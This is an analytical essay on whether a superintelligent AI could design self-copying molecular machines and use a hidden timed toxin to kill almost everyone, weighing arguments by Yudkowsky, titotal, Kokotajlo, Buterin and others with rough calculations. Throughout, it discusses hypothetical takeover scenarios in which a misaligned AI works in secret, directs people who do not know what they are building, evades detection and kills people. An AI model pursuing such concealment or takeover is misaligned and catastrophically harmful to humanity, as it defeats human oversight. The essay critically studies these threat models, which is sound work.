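AlphaFold predicts the shape of a known chain of amino acids, usually one that evolution has already selected because it folds reliably. Designing a new molecular machine instead requires finding a chain that will do a particular job, out of about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids. Besides having the right shape, the machine has to move in the right order, hold its parts firmly and let them go, and avoid sticking to everything else around it.

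AlphaFold could also learn from decades of laboratory results and billions of years of evolution, but nobody has comparable data on diamondoid machines. An AI could generate some data with simulations, but the Nanofactory Collaboration's two simulations of placing carbon on diamond gave very different results, so the AI would need experiments to find out which model to trust.

Protein design has nevertheless made great progress. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington announced a computer-designed protein with a shape not known in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. By then, AI tools could propose large numbers of new proteins, including ones that attach to a chosen molecule. Researchers have also designed working enzymes, although these are usually slower than the best natural ones. Other designed proteins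 fit together like an axle and a ring, but they shift between positions at random, so they do not yet work as a motor.

Protein designers still make and test many candidates to find a few that work, and by 2026 nobody had designed anything like a ribosome from scratch. The first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is therefore mostly complete, and part of the second is under way. The remaining steps go from soft proteins to stiff machines and then to replicators, and success with proteins is much weaker evidence that those steps are achievable.

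### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called the replicators "diamondoid bacteria". The earliest use of the phrase that titotal could find in 2023 was a Twitter post by Yudkowsky from 15 September 2021. Google Scholar had no results for it, and nearly everyone who used it was quoting Yudkowsky.

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement around AI risk, called the phrase "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss the whole subject. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, used it as an example of a future technology that feels unreal but might still be developed. titotal complained that it sounds like an established scientific term, so readers who look it up and find nothing will assume that Yudkowsky is making things up.

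It is also odd to chemists, who use "diamondoid" for small cage-shaped hydrocarbons such as adamantane, which has ten carbon atoms. Advocates of molecular manufacturing use the word more loosely, and some include aluminium oxide, which contains no carbon. Yudkowsky seems to have used "bacteria" to mean machines about the size of a bacterium that copy themselves as bacteria do but are made of stronger materials.

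When titotal published his article, he thought Yudkowsky had already stopped using the phrase. Yudkowsky came to describe the machines as "covalently bonded" instead. This description avoids an unfamiliar word and points to the difference his argument depends on, between the strong bonds in diamond and the weak attractions that hold a protein in shape.

The new wording is less strange but still imprecise, because proteins and wood also contain covalent bonds. Both descriptions combine the self-copying of bacteria with the stiffness of diamond, and nobody has yet produced anything that has both.

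## 2022 to 2026: could a superintelligence design and build such machines?

Few of the people who have argued publicly about this question make molecular machines for a living. titotal simulates materials at the nanoscale, but he warned that he was not an expert on the specific topics he covered. Most of his opponents have less training in chemistry than he has. Their arguments are still worth following because many are specific enough to check.

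### Can engineered machines outdo cells?

If Anyone Builds It expects a superintelligence to find cells fairly easy to improve on, mainly because evolution is such a slow designer. Suppose a mutation helps its carriers to have 3 percent more offspring, which is a large advantage. It is still about 94 percent likely to die out by chance. If it survives, the number of generations it needs to spread through the whole population is about

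2 ln(N) / s,

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. The website gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but its own formula gives about 921, so the larger figure seems to assume an advantage of 1 percent. The slip does no harm to the argument. An engineer can change a design in an afternoon.

The human eye, like the giraffe's nerve, is poorly designed. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a hole in the back, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the nerves behind, and have no blind spot. Evolution also has difficulty producing wheels, because a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other and would have to evolve together. *If Anyone Builds It* counts only three cases of this, all of them molecular motors in cells.

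A blogger who writes about chemistry as bhauth disputed that example in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), listing several other proteins that rotate, including some that unwind, copy or repair DNA. Whether they all count as wheels depends on the definition. But bhauth also argued, more simply, that rotation is rare because it is seldom useful. A protein that flips back and forth between two shapes can do most of the same jobs, and it is smaller and easier to evolve. If that is right, the shortage of wheels is poor evidence that evolution has missed good designs, though the blind spot is still a flaw.

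The most detailed example in If Anyone Builds It is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, with a pressure tank of diamond or sapphire-like crystal. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand about 100,000 atmospheres, and he designed it to run at 1,000 to leave a hundredfold safety margin. At that pressure, the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells, enough for somebody to hold their breath for about four hours. Freitas also worked out how it would draw energy from sugar in the blood, how its sensors and small computer would work, and whether it would sink.

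If Anyone Builds It concedes that Freitas's exact design might not work and would almost certainly run into trouble somewhere. The design is still good evidence that natural red blood cells are far from the limit for carrying oxygen, because storing gas under pressure is well-understood physics. But it is weak evidence about replicators, because the device can't copy itself and the design includes nothing to make more of them. Human red blood cells can't copy themselves either, but bone marrow makes about two million of them every second from food.

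Cells do better on efficiency. If Anyone Builds It describes the molecular wheels in cells as "incredibly thermodynamically efficient", meaning that they waste very little energy. But photosynthesis is much less efficient. Most crops store about 1 percent or less of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 percent into electricity. Many algae take ten to twenty hours to double their number, and the fastest strain the website mentions takes just over two hours. A machine that captured sunlight twenty times as well could in principle grow up to twenty times as fast, if sunlight were the only limit on its growth. However, solar panels are made in factories, and nobody knows how much of their advantage would remain if they also had to build copies of themselves.

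A commenter on bhauth's post thought there were fairly good arguments that bacteria are already near several physical limits, but added that this would not protect them from a competitor. An organism can be as good as possible at one combination of speed, toughness and efficiency and still lose to something with a different combination. This seems right, and it means that efficiency arguments can rule out a replicator that beats cells at everything, but the extinction scenario doesn't require one.

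### The argument over weak bonds

Yudkowsky usually explains that biology can be improved because weak forces hold proteins in shape. In a comment that bhauth quotes, he said that flesh is weaker than diamond, even though both contain strong carbon bonds, because a material breaks at its weakest point. Similarly, steel beams ten centimetres thick are not much use if the welds between them are only one centimetre thick.

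bhauth replied that this confuses the strength of a bond with the strength of an object. Large objects usually break because a crack spreads through them, so a flaw in the material can matter more than the bonds. Tests on thin films of artificial diamond a few millimetres wide found that they broke at 230 to 410 megapascals of tension, which is no better than ordinary structural steel. Spider silk can be stronger than steel for its volume. The strong fibres in wood can beat steel for their weight, even though weak forces carry much of the load from one fibre to the next. Those forces are enough because each fibre has so much surface for them to act on.

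This is a good correction, but it has limited bearing on replicators. The diamond films were large enough to see with the naked eye, so they had room for many flaws. A machine a micron across might have none, and its strength would then depend much more on its bonds. But it is not obvious why a replicator would need to be so strong. Another reader pointed out that a machine living on trees would not have to grow taller than them, since it could consume them from the ground. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that machines made of stronger materials could cut through living cells much as a lawnmower cuts grass. But being eaten is a different danger from being poisoned, and a machine carrying a poison would not need to cut through anything.

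Weak bonds also have uses. An enzyme holds a molecule weakly, helps it react and lets it go. Smalley's sticky-fingers problem arises when a tool can hold its cargo only by bonding to it strongly. titotal expected any solution to rely on ordinary bonds, perhaps with weaker forces to pick things up and put them down, as he thought biology does. CBN Nano Technologies has since avoided the problem for one reaction on silicon without using weak forces, but each of its tools can be used only once. A machine that had to pick things up and release them millions of times would still benefit from holding them weakly.

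This leaves designers with a tradeoff, which a reader named Muireall described in a comment on titotal's article. Diamondoid machinery is attractive mainly because it should be stiff enough to put every atom where the designer wants it. If the designer gives up stiffness to make the chemistry easier, parts drift, each step works only some of the time, and the machine needs many other mechanisms to repair and recycle what goes wrong, so it starts to look like a cell. It might be a better cell, but much of the argument for its superiority depended on stiffness.

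### Could enzymes make diamond?

If Anyone Builds It suggests starting with ribosomes, since the proteins they make can help build other materials. The book calls it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce tiny devices that handle individual atoms and build things not made of protein. Evolution would be unlikely to produce such a device, because a half-finished one is no use to an organism.

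The claim is plausible for some materials but much less so for diamond. Yudkowsky had written that there was little reason to think diamond-making enzymes would be physically difficult, rather than just hard for evolution to find. bhauth called this "very wrong". Bone is mostly calcium phosphate, whose ingredients dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them to where the body needs them. Diamond has no such ingredients, and adding a carbon atom to it requires first making a fragment so reactive that it would attack almost anything nearby, including the enzyme.

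A reader objected that enzymes routinely join carbon atoms together, for example when they make fat. bhauth answered that the enzymes depend on other nearby groups of atoms to steady the molecule halfway through the reaction. Many of these reactions also need a carbon atom to form a temporary double bond. Inside diamond, every carbon atom has four carbon neighbours. An atom that already has three of them fixed in place can't form the double bond, so adding the fourth is especially hard. The diamond also blocks more than half of the space around the site where the enzyme would have to work. The reader accepted that the task would be very hard but could still think of a few routes that might be possible.

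bhauth went further and claimed that no microscopic system could make these reactive fragments, because they need extreme conditions inside a large container. That is too strong as a claim about all machines. It is a good argument against enzymes in water, but Drexler proposed rigid tools in a sealed space without any water. Nobody has shown that such a space is impossible at a small scale. It would be difficult, though, since every atom of raw material would have to pass through the wall of the machine without letting water in.

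titotal had a related doubt about the step from soft machines to hard ones. A biological robot might hold the first diamondoid tools, but he did not see how it would stop two of them from sticking together. He also wondered why anyone would prefer a wobbly biological arm to a precise microscope under computer control. The obvious answer is numbers, because cells can make enormous quantities of small arms and a laboratory has only a few microscopes. Large numbers would not help if each arm was too unsteady to do the job.

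### Repair

The journal article *All but diamonds* describes bone, silk, shell and skin as full of defects and internal boundaries, which they tolerate or repair. This is partly why living materials last. Diamond lasts without repair, but it is inflexible and cannot adapt.

A cell can also take a damaged protein apart and reuse the amino acids, because the links between them are fairly easy to cut. A machine with a damaged diamond part would have to remove it piece by piece, which takes a lot of energy, or throw it away. This might not matter if the machines copied themselves quickly enough to replace the broken ones and could find enough raw material. In the slower version of the extinction scenario, however, the machines have to wait in the open or inside people's bodies until a set time. Damage would build up as they waited, so machines that couldn't be repaired would need to be very durable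 or have plenty of replacements.

These objections weaken the idea that a designer could combine a bacterium's ability to copy itself with the hardness of diamond without any trade-off. They don't show that cells are the best possible replicators.

### Why simulation is expensive

Even if better machines are possible, the AI would still have to find a working design, and titotal rejected the idea that better theory could make experiments unnecessary. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how electrons behave in a molecule, but solving them exactly is impractical for all but the smallest systems.

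The reason is how fast the problem grows. An exact description of n electrons depends on the positions of all of them together, which means 3n coordinates. On a coarse grid with ten points for each coordinate, a computer would have to store

10^(3n)

numbers. A single carbon atom has six electrons and would need 10^18 of them. Two carbon atoms would need 10^36, far more than all the computers in the world could hold. Thinking faster doesn't shrink this number. A large quantum computer might in principle avoid the problem, but existing ones are nowhere near large enough for a machine with millions of atoms.

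Chemists therefore use approximations. The Nanofactory Collaboration used one of the most popular, density functional theory, which works with the average density of the electrons instead of tracking them all at once. The computation required usually grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms takes eight times as much computation. Going from 200 atoms to the 70 million in Freitas's smallest replicator would take about 4 × 10^16 times as much. A designer would instead use quantum methods only where bonds form and break, and simpler mechanics for the rest. Even so, titotal noted that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

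The approximations also make errors, and small errors in energy can cause large errors in the result. The rate of a reaction driven by heat is roughly proportional to

e^(−E / k_B T),

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a simulation puts the barrier to an unwanted reaction 0.1 electronvolts too high, which is a common size of error for these methods. At room temperature, the reaction will then happen about 50 times as often as the simulation predicts. An error of 0.2 electronvolts makes it more than 2,000 times as frequent. A replicator may be able to tolerate only one mistake in tens of millions of steps, so errors like these could decide whether the design works.

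The designer can reduce this problem by restricting the machine to reactions with wide margins, where an error of 0.2 electronvolts makes no practical difference. Drexler took a similar approach in Nanosystems. This restriction leaves fewer reactions to choose from, which again raises Smalley's question of whether there would be enough.

In 2023 titotal thought AI would speed up some calculations and make a few larger ones possible. He guessed that if the Nanofactory Collaboration had started then, it would have got slightly more accurate results and perhaps published a few more papers. His estimate now looks too modest. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million quantum calculations, which researchers use to train AI models that predict the forces between atoms in a fraction of the time. But a model trained on approximate calculations also reproduces their errors, so it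 makes a simulation faster without making it more accurate than the method behind those calculations.

### Why experiments take time

An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. titotal contrasted this with laboratory work, where people have to order parts and wait for them, prepare samples and maintain equipment. They also spend much of their time working out what went wrong in the last experiment. He said that no AI at the time could tell you that a careless colleague had been contaminating your samples.

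He thought an AI working in secret would either have to rely on people in ordinary laboratories, and work at their pace, or need a highly specialised automated laboratory. People would have to build that laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. The AI couldn't use nanotechnology to build it, since it would not have any yet.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that an AI would need some experiments but lists several ways to speed them up:

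- think for longer and find a faster test that is equally reliable
- run many quick but less reliable tests at the same time
- combine many tests in one experiment and work out afterwards what caused what
- build devices that carry out the experiments faster

It also notes that AI systems have learned to control robots, sometimes by training entirely in simulation. Elsewhere, *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person and concludes that testing would not slow it down much.

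Combining the results of many unreliable tests can give a very reliable answer. If a quick test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests will be right about 98 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent. But if all 25 tests use the same contaminated sample, they may all be wrong in the same way, and repeating them will only make you more confident of the wrong answer.

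Faster thinking can shorten a research project only to a limited extent, because experiments still take time. In a hypothetical project, human scientists would spend five years thinking and five years waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in under five hours, but the project would still take about five years, half as long as before. To go faster, the AI would have to cut the waiting. If it needed only a tenth as many rounds of experiments and each took a tenth as long, the waiting would fall to about 18 days.

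The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many rounds of testing are unavoidable. A superintelligence would very likely need fewer experiments than human scientists, who waste many by repeating other people's failures, overlooking patterns in their data and choosing tests for convenience. But it can only run tests in parallel if it already knows what to test. When building a replicator, each machine has to exist before it can help make the next, so the AI can't test the third machine while it is still waiting for the first. Each stage may also bring an unexpected problem.

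The website's comparison with robots makes its case look stronger than it is. Engineers know the laws that govern a robot's limbs, and a computer can simulate them with little computing power. The chemistry of a new molecular machine takes far more to simulate, and there are more ways it could behave unexpectedly. The delay could be short if the AI can choose very predictable designs, but *If Anyone Builds It* lists ways to save time without estimating how much each would save.

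### The exchange between titotal and Kokotajlo

The best attempt to put numbers on the question came from an argument under titotal's article in September and October 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, agreed that ordinary human research would probably not produce nanofactories soon. He thought the important question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less, because if they needed ten years or more, they would probably have found a better way to take over the world by then.

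He broke the question into three parts. Is a self-copying nanofactory possible at all? If it is, could a galactic empire of superintelligences build one in a million years? If so, how few resources and how little time would be enough? He used the extreme case in the second question to separate what is impossible from what only takes a lot of work.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory is possible in diamondoid | maybe 80 percent | somewhere from 0 to 10 percent |
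| Something of the kind is possible in some material | 95 percent | above 95 percent |
| The galactic empire could build it, if it is possible | "of course" | almost certain |
| A million superintelligences could build it in a few years | about 50 percent | "my guess would still be no" |
| It would consist of diamondoid | about 5 percent | no figure |

The agreement in the second row is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo was talking about something dramatically more impressive and easier to program than ordinary life. titotal meant only something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses, so a slightly improved bacterium would satisfy his claim. He had "no idea" how impressive the limit might be.

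Their largest numerical disagreement was about diamondoid. titotal thought that using diamondoid machines to build more of them would take many steps, and that a single unworkable step would ruin the process. Simulations had already found some candidates for such a step, such as tools that fuse together. He gave his range before CBN Nano Technologies published its results on reliably placing carbon on silicon. Those results are a reason to raise his range somewhat, but they don't solve the problem of fusing tools. Kokotajlo was much more optimistic that diamondoid could work, but he still thought it an unlikely choice, because there are so many other materials that a superintelligence would probably find one that was good enough long before it perfected the best one.

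Both men therefore doubted that the first nanofactory would contain diamondoid, the material Yudkowsky named his "diamondoid bacteria" after. This hardly matters to Kokotajlo's position, but it matters more to anyone who relies on Nanosystems for confidence, because its calculations depend on very stiff materials and do not carry over to other materials the AI might use.

### What Kokotajlo's 50 percent assumes

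Kokotajlo reasoned that nobody knows how much more research a nanofactory would need. It might be ten times as much as people have done so far, or a trillion times. He therefore spread his probability over many orders of magnitude, with less on the smallest amounts because human efforts have not come close. A million superintelligences could do enough research to cover much of that range, so he found it plausible that they would succeed.

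An example with invented numbers shows how much the AI's chance of success depends on the type of research. Suppose the work needed is between one and a trillion times what people have done, with equal probability for each of the 12 orders of magnitude. If the AI can do a million times as much as people have done, it covers six of the 12 and has a 50 percent chance. That multiple may be reasonable if the main obstacle is a shortage of ideas. If the main obstacle is laboratory work, and the AI can do only a hundred times as much of it as people have done, it covers two orders of magnitude and the chance falls to about 17 percent.

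Kokotajlo was unsure whether the main limit would be experimental data or computing power for simulations, but he did not expect it to be a shortage of good ideas. titotal thought experiments would be the limit for an AI trying to work in secret. The two therefore agreed more about the science than their conclusions suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement was about the AI's circumstances, such as whether it would have to work in secret.

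Kokotajlo imagined a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". People would do the physical work, but he denied that this would limit the AI to a human pace. He thought they might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a few years at most. His estimate did not assume secrecy, which he said would probably make the job significantly harder. He also thought a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030, because making the first one would be the difficult part.

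titotal called that last prediction "a very wild claim" and doubted that so many systems would cooperate. They would presumably have different goals, and some might betray the others to gain an advantage with humans. He also expected somebody in the obedient nation to warn the outside world. If the AI could control minds well enough to prevent this, he asked, why would it need nanotechnology?

This is a strong objection to the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI has only a communication channel and has to hide what it is doing. The 50 percent figure is for an AI with a whole country at its disposal, so even someone who accepts it would have to lower it for an AI that must work through a few people who don't know what they are making. Kokotajlo could reply that the secret version is only one way to use nanotechnology, and that an AI which already controlled a country might not need to hide.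 But that AI would have gained a great deal of power without replicators, so replicators would no longer explain how it gained that power.

Kokotajlo introduced the 50 percent as a wild guess and later said he had more or less made it up. He told titotal that, as far as he could tell, titotal was doing the same. titotal described his own answers as personal guesses by someone who is not an experimentalist, and advised readers to take anyone's views on two speculative technologies at once "with a double grain of salt". The two figures are useful for seeing where the two disagree, but averaging them would not produce a reliable estimate.

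Ben Snodin, who keeps a collection of material on extreme risks from nanotechnology, argued that if molecular nanotechnology is very hard, it would probably come fairly late in a period when AI is speeding up all technology, even if it came soon by the calendar. An AI would have many other new inventions before then, and so would the people defending themselves against it, if they had trustworthy AI systems of their own.

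Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a more careful way to settle arguments like this one in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. Debaters would choose one precisely defined technology, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimate the time or resources it would need. Kokotajlo and titotal defined the technology differently and pictured different circumstances for the AI. If they had agreed on both first, they could have spent more of the exchange on the number of experiments, which neither tried to estimate.

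### AI in the laboratory by late 2026

The closest existing evidence comes from AI systems that help to plan, run or interpret experiments, though none of them is a superintelligence. Their mistakes are weak evidence about what a much better system could work out, but that system would still have to wait about as long for a sample to react or a cell to grow.

If an AI helped discover a new enzyme system using findings from scientists who had studied the system for years, its contribution could be real. It would support the claim that scientists miss useful information in their data, but it would not show that the AI could have made the discovery without their data. Discovering an enzyme system is also an easier kind of problem than inventing a molecular machine, since the enzymes already work.

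Automated laboratories give some evidence about speed. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that computers have predicted. They reported that it had made roughly two-thirds of nearly 60 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reviewed the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had often misidentified known compounds as new ones.

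The robots had done the physical work quickly, but identifying what they had made was difficult. A superintelligence would probably interpret the measurements much better than A-Lab's software did. It might also realise that the measurements were not good enough to identify the products, and it would then have to order different measurements and wait for the results.

A newer trial gave an AI more control over the choice of experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the model GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory to improve a method of making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, an average of about 6,000 per round, and the companies said that this cut the cost by 40 percent. This is the kind of parallel testing that If Anyone Builds It describes, and present-day AI can already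 direct it. However, the trial improved an existing method, and the AI had to wait for each round to finish before it could use the results to plan the next.

Companies are building these automated laboratories because they are useful, which weakens half of titotal's dilemma. He assumed that an AI would have to get a specialised automated laboratory built for its own purposes. The companies' laboratories are still specialised, though, and skill with liquids or powders does not transfer easily to placing single carbon atoms in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. People also own and supply the laboratories and can inspect their work. titotal thought that "if we bother to look", there would be a very good chance of catching an AI that tried to build nanotechnology.

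To show that thought can largely replace experiment, an AI would have to design a new kind of molecular machine without years of human research on the same system, and the machine would have to work after one or two rounds of testing. Nothing described above meets this standard.

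## 2025 to 2026: could a hidden poison reach everyone?

A misaligned AI that could design and build replicators would still need a way to kill people with them, which Yudkowsky had left open in 2022. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested one in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In their scenario, replicators spread unseen until almost every human carries at least one, then all release a toxin at a set time, killing almost everyone at once.

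The passage is only a few sentences long and gives no evidence that the machines could reach so many people, wait unnoticed or act together. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on it, and they kept molecular manufacturing out of the takeover story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It*. That story, about an AI called Sable, includes a global pandemic in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version.

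Molecular machines and a toxin do appear in chapter 9, at the end of the story, when the AI is pushing its technology close to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies in that chapter "all speculative, in a sense". They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to those limits than about which inventions it would use.

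Refuting the poisoning would therefore leave most of the book's argument intact. It would do more to weaken the nanotechnology scenario, in which the machines leave nobody alive.

### Reaching people everywhere

People live in deserts, in the Arctic and in crowded cities, and they spend much of their time indoors. A machine that spread to all these places would have to keep working in frost, strong sunlight, rain and dust. Living things usually cope with such variety by evolving into many species, each suited to only some conditions.

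Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about whether anything could spread so widely. One said that viruses would have benefited from doing so for a hundred million years or more, and that their failure suggested it was very hard. Another replied that large animals would have benefited from evolving machine guns, too. He added that invasive species, including microbes, keep moving into habitats that no similar organism had occupied.

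Invasive species are evidence that evolution has left some niches open, but they don't show that anything could fill all of them at once. A weed can spread across a continent and still miss some fields. The other arguments in the exchange rely on intuition about what evolution would have produced by now.

Covid-19 spread to most of the world within months, but the Pacific island country of Tuvalu had no outbreak until late 2022. Tuvalu had closed its borders because its government knew about the disease. Nobody would close borders against a threat they had not noticed, so the example shows that isolation can work, but not that it would work against a hidden poison.

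If Anyone Builds It itself makes one exception, for somebody who has spent the past month on a submarine. A nuclear missile submarine has a crew of roughly 150 and can stay at sea for more than two months. Such crews are a small part of the world's population, but because of them the attack as described would fall short of extinction.

### Surviving inside the body

A machine that reached someone would have to stay in the body and keep working. The body clears out many foreign particles, and immune cells swallow others. The machines in the story also run on sunlight, so inside the body they would need another source of energy or have to manage without one.

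If Anyone Builds It discusses Freitas's artificial red blood cell and concedes that compatibility with the body can be "a huge issue" for anything that goes inside a person. It responds that diamond hardly reacts with anything, and that some medical devices already have diamond-like coatings. These coatings are good evidence that the body can tolerate such a surface on a device that a doctor has put in place.

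They are weaker evidence about tiny loose particles. Quartz and asbestos are also chemically stable, but breathing in their dust can scar the lungs and cause cancer. A particle's size and shape matter as well as its chemistry. But miners can carry dust in their lungs for decades, so a small solid object can remain in the body for a long time.

Unlike dust, a machine would have to keep its moving parts working and eventually release its poison, and proteins from the body stick to almost any foreign surface within minutes. Many of the glucose sensors that people with diabetes wear under the skin last only about two weeks, partly because of the body's reaction to them. One implanted type lasts a year, so better design helps, but nobody knows how much it could help a machine thousands of times smaller.

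### Waiting without a mistake

The machines would have to stay dormant until they had reached almost everyone. If even a few went off early, they would kill people while there was still time to investigate. Suppose that each person carries just one machine and that it has a small chance r of releasing its poison early on any given day. Over 30 days, the expected number of early poisonings is

8.2 billion × 30 × r.

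The failure rates below are invented:

| Chance of early release, per machine per day | Expected early poisonings in 30 days |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 246,000 |
| One in a billion | 246 |
| One in a trillion | 0.25 |

To expect fewer than one early poisoning, the AI would need each machine's failure rate to be below about one in 246 billion per day. Testing for such a low rate would be very hard, because it would take about 246 billion machine-days to see one failure. Replication would make failures more likely, because some copies would contain errors and a damaged machine can fail in ways its designer never considered.

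The chickenpox virus is good evidence that something can lie dormant in the body for years. It stays in nerve cells for decades, but it returns as shingles in only about a third of people, and at a different time in each, so it doesn't support the idea that a hidden poison could act as reliably as the scenario requires.

The requirements also conflict, because the more people who carried the machines, the more chances there would be for somebody to find one. Somebody would have to find a machine directly, since so small a mass of them would not give off the telltale heat that Freitas calculated. Hospitals examine blood and tissue from huge numbers of patients every day, and scientists sample air, soil and water. One unexplained object in a sample from anywhere in the world would be enough to start an investigation. Nobody has data on whether people would understand the object in time and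 be able to do anything about it.

### Acting at the same time

In the story, nobody has time to react because all the machines act together. If each machine used its own timer, the timers would need to be accurate to about one part in 720 to stay within an hour of each other after 30 days. An ordinary quartz watch is much more accurate than that, but its crystal is a few millimetres long, far too big for a machine the size of a bacterium. The human body clock is made of much smaller parts but is less accurate. In experiments without daylight or clocks, people's daily rhythm averages about 24 hours and 11 minutes, an error of five and a half hours over a month.

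Even a simultaneous release would not make everyone die at the same time. People differ in size, age and health, which affects how quickly a poison works and whether it kills. Some people would already be in hospital when the poison was released.

This objection is weaker than the others, though. A few hours' warning might not help people who already carried a machine. It would matter more to people the machines had not reached, who could take shelter, and to anyone able to attack the AI. Poor timing would let some people survive, but it would not stop the attack.

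### The dispute over a "clean victory"

A related argument concerned AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI that controls most of the world's industry uses germs instead of replicators. The germs silently infect almost everyone before the AI triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who survive in bunkers and submarines.

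Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this victory was too easy, because a world advanced enough to build such an AI would also have much better defences. Cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, faster testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and Buterin suggests a range of perhaps 10 to 20.

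He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But all three of his factors are guesses, and even the top of his range would only just stop measles. One case leads to about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or less, but dividing by 10 could leave it as high as 1.8.

The calculation also doesn't apply to replicators, because a machine that copies itself outdoors can reach people without spreading from person to person, as a germ usually must. Buterin's points about cleaner air and early detection are still relevant. He argued that widespread, rapid testing would make it very hard for a hidden attack to cover the world "without setting off alarms". The technologies he described were still under development and not yet in place everywhere.

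His most useful point is that imperfect defences could still deter an attack. An AI that was already powerful might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing. But this would not deter an AI that had nothing to lose because it expected people to shut it down anyway.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that such defences might prevent a single attack from wiping out humanity, but denied that they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. By then, in his scenario, it commands a vast force of robots built in the United States and China. He also doubted that people would have a trustworthy rival AI to help them, because the leading companies would have merged or built misaligned systems of their own.

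Both men are reasoning about technologies that don't exist, and Buterin calls his own arguments speculative. Kokotajlo's reply concedes that a hidden poisoning can fail to kill everyone, but in his version the AI still wins because it already has an army.

### Who would be left

The United Nations estimates that about 8.2 billion people are alive. The number of survivors depends on how close the death rate gets to 100 percent:

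| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.9 percent | 8.2 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
| 99.999 percent | 82,000 |
| 99.99999 percent | 820 |

To kill any one person, a machine has to reach them, survive in their body, stay dormant and then kill them on time. If each step works for 99.9 percent of the people for whom the earlier steps worked, about 33 million people survive. At 99.999 percent per step, about 330,000 survive. Either attack would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would not cause human extinction.

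If q is the chance that the attack misses a given person, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that nobody survives is approximately

e^(−8.2 billion × q).

For an even chance of killing everyone, q would have to be about one in 12 billion. People would often escape together, as a ship's crew would, which makes the standard slightly easier to meet. If they escaped only in groups of 100, q could be about one in 118 million. But each group would have a better chance of surviving afterwards than 100 people scattered around the world.

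This is why the supplement's phrase "almost every human" is a much weaker claim than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need another mechanism to eliminate all the survivors.

A small population might still die out. *Extinction in population dynamics* describes the minimum viable population, biologists' term for the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. In the paper's mathematical model, a larger refuge makes extinction less likely, but the probability never falls to zero.

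Estimates for humans vary because researchers imagine different circumstances. *World ships* (2020), a study of spacecraft that would carry people for generations, compares several. Smith favours a population in the thousands, near a figure of about 7,500 for wild vertebrates, because people sealed in a ship have nowhere to go when disaster strikes. Moore is more optimistic about small groups because in the past they have usually had plenty of land and could move when local conditions became bad.

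By either standard, 82,000 people living together would have a good chance of surviving. They would be in much more danger if they were spread over the world in a thousand isolated groups of 82, and a group without enough women of childbearing age would die out unless it found other people. But if nothing was hunting them, survivors of a poisoning could move around the whole planet, which puts them closer to Moore's case than Smith's.

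Forecasters consider human extinction through AI much less likely than an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the population within five years. In a survey reported in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert gave such a disaster a 12 percent chance and extinction a 3 percent chance. For superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, the medians were 2 percent and 0.4 percent. These figures measure opinions, which can't be based on any record of past extinctions by AI.

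### What an AI in control could do afterwards

Defenders of the scenario have a good reply to the arithmetic, which is that survivors would have to rebuild in a world controlled by a superintelligence. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* compares such an AI to a technological civilisation whose industry keeps growing. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic is slowed by immunity, but this growth would continue until the AI ran short of matter and energy. The survivors would then lose their habitat, as in Bostrom's 2014 version of the scenario.

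Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely result of rushing into superintelligence is that the AI uses up the Earth for its own ends. They add that they don't mean the title of their book as a claim of complete certainty.

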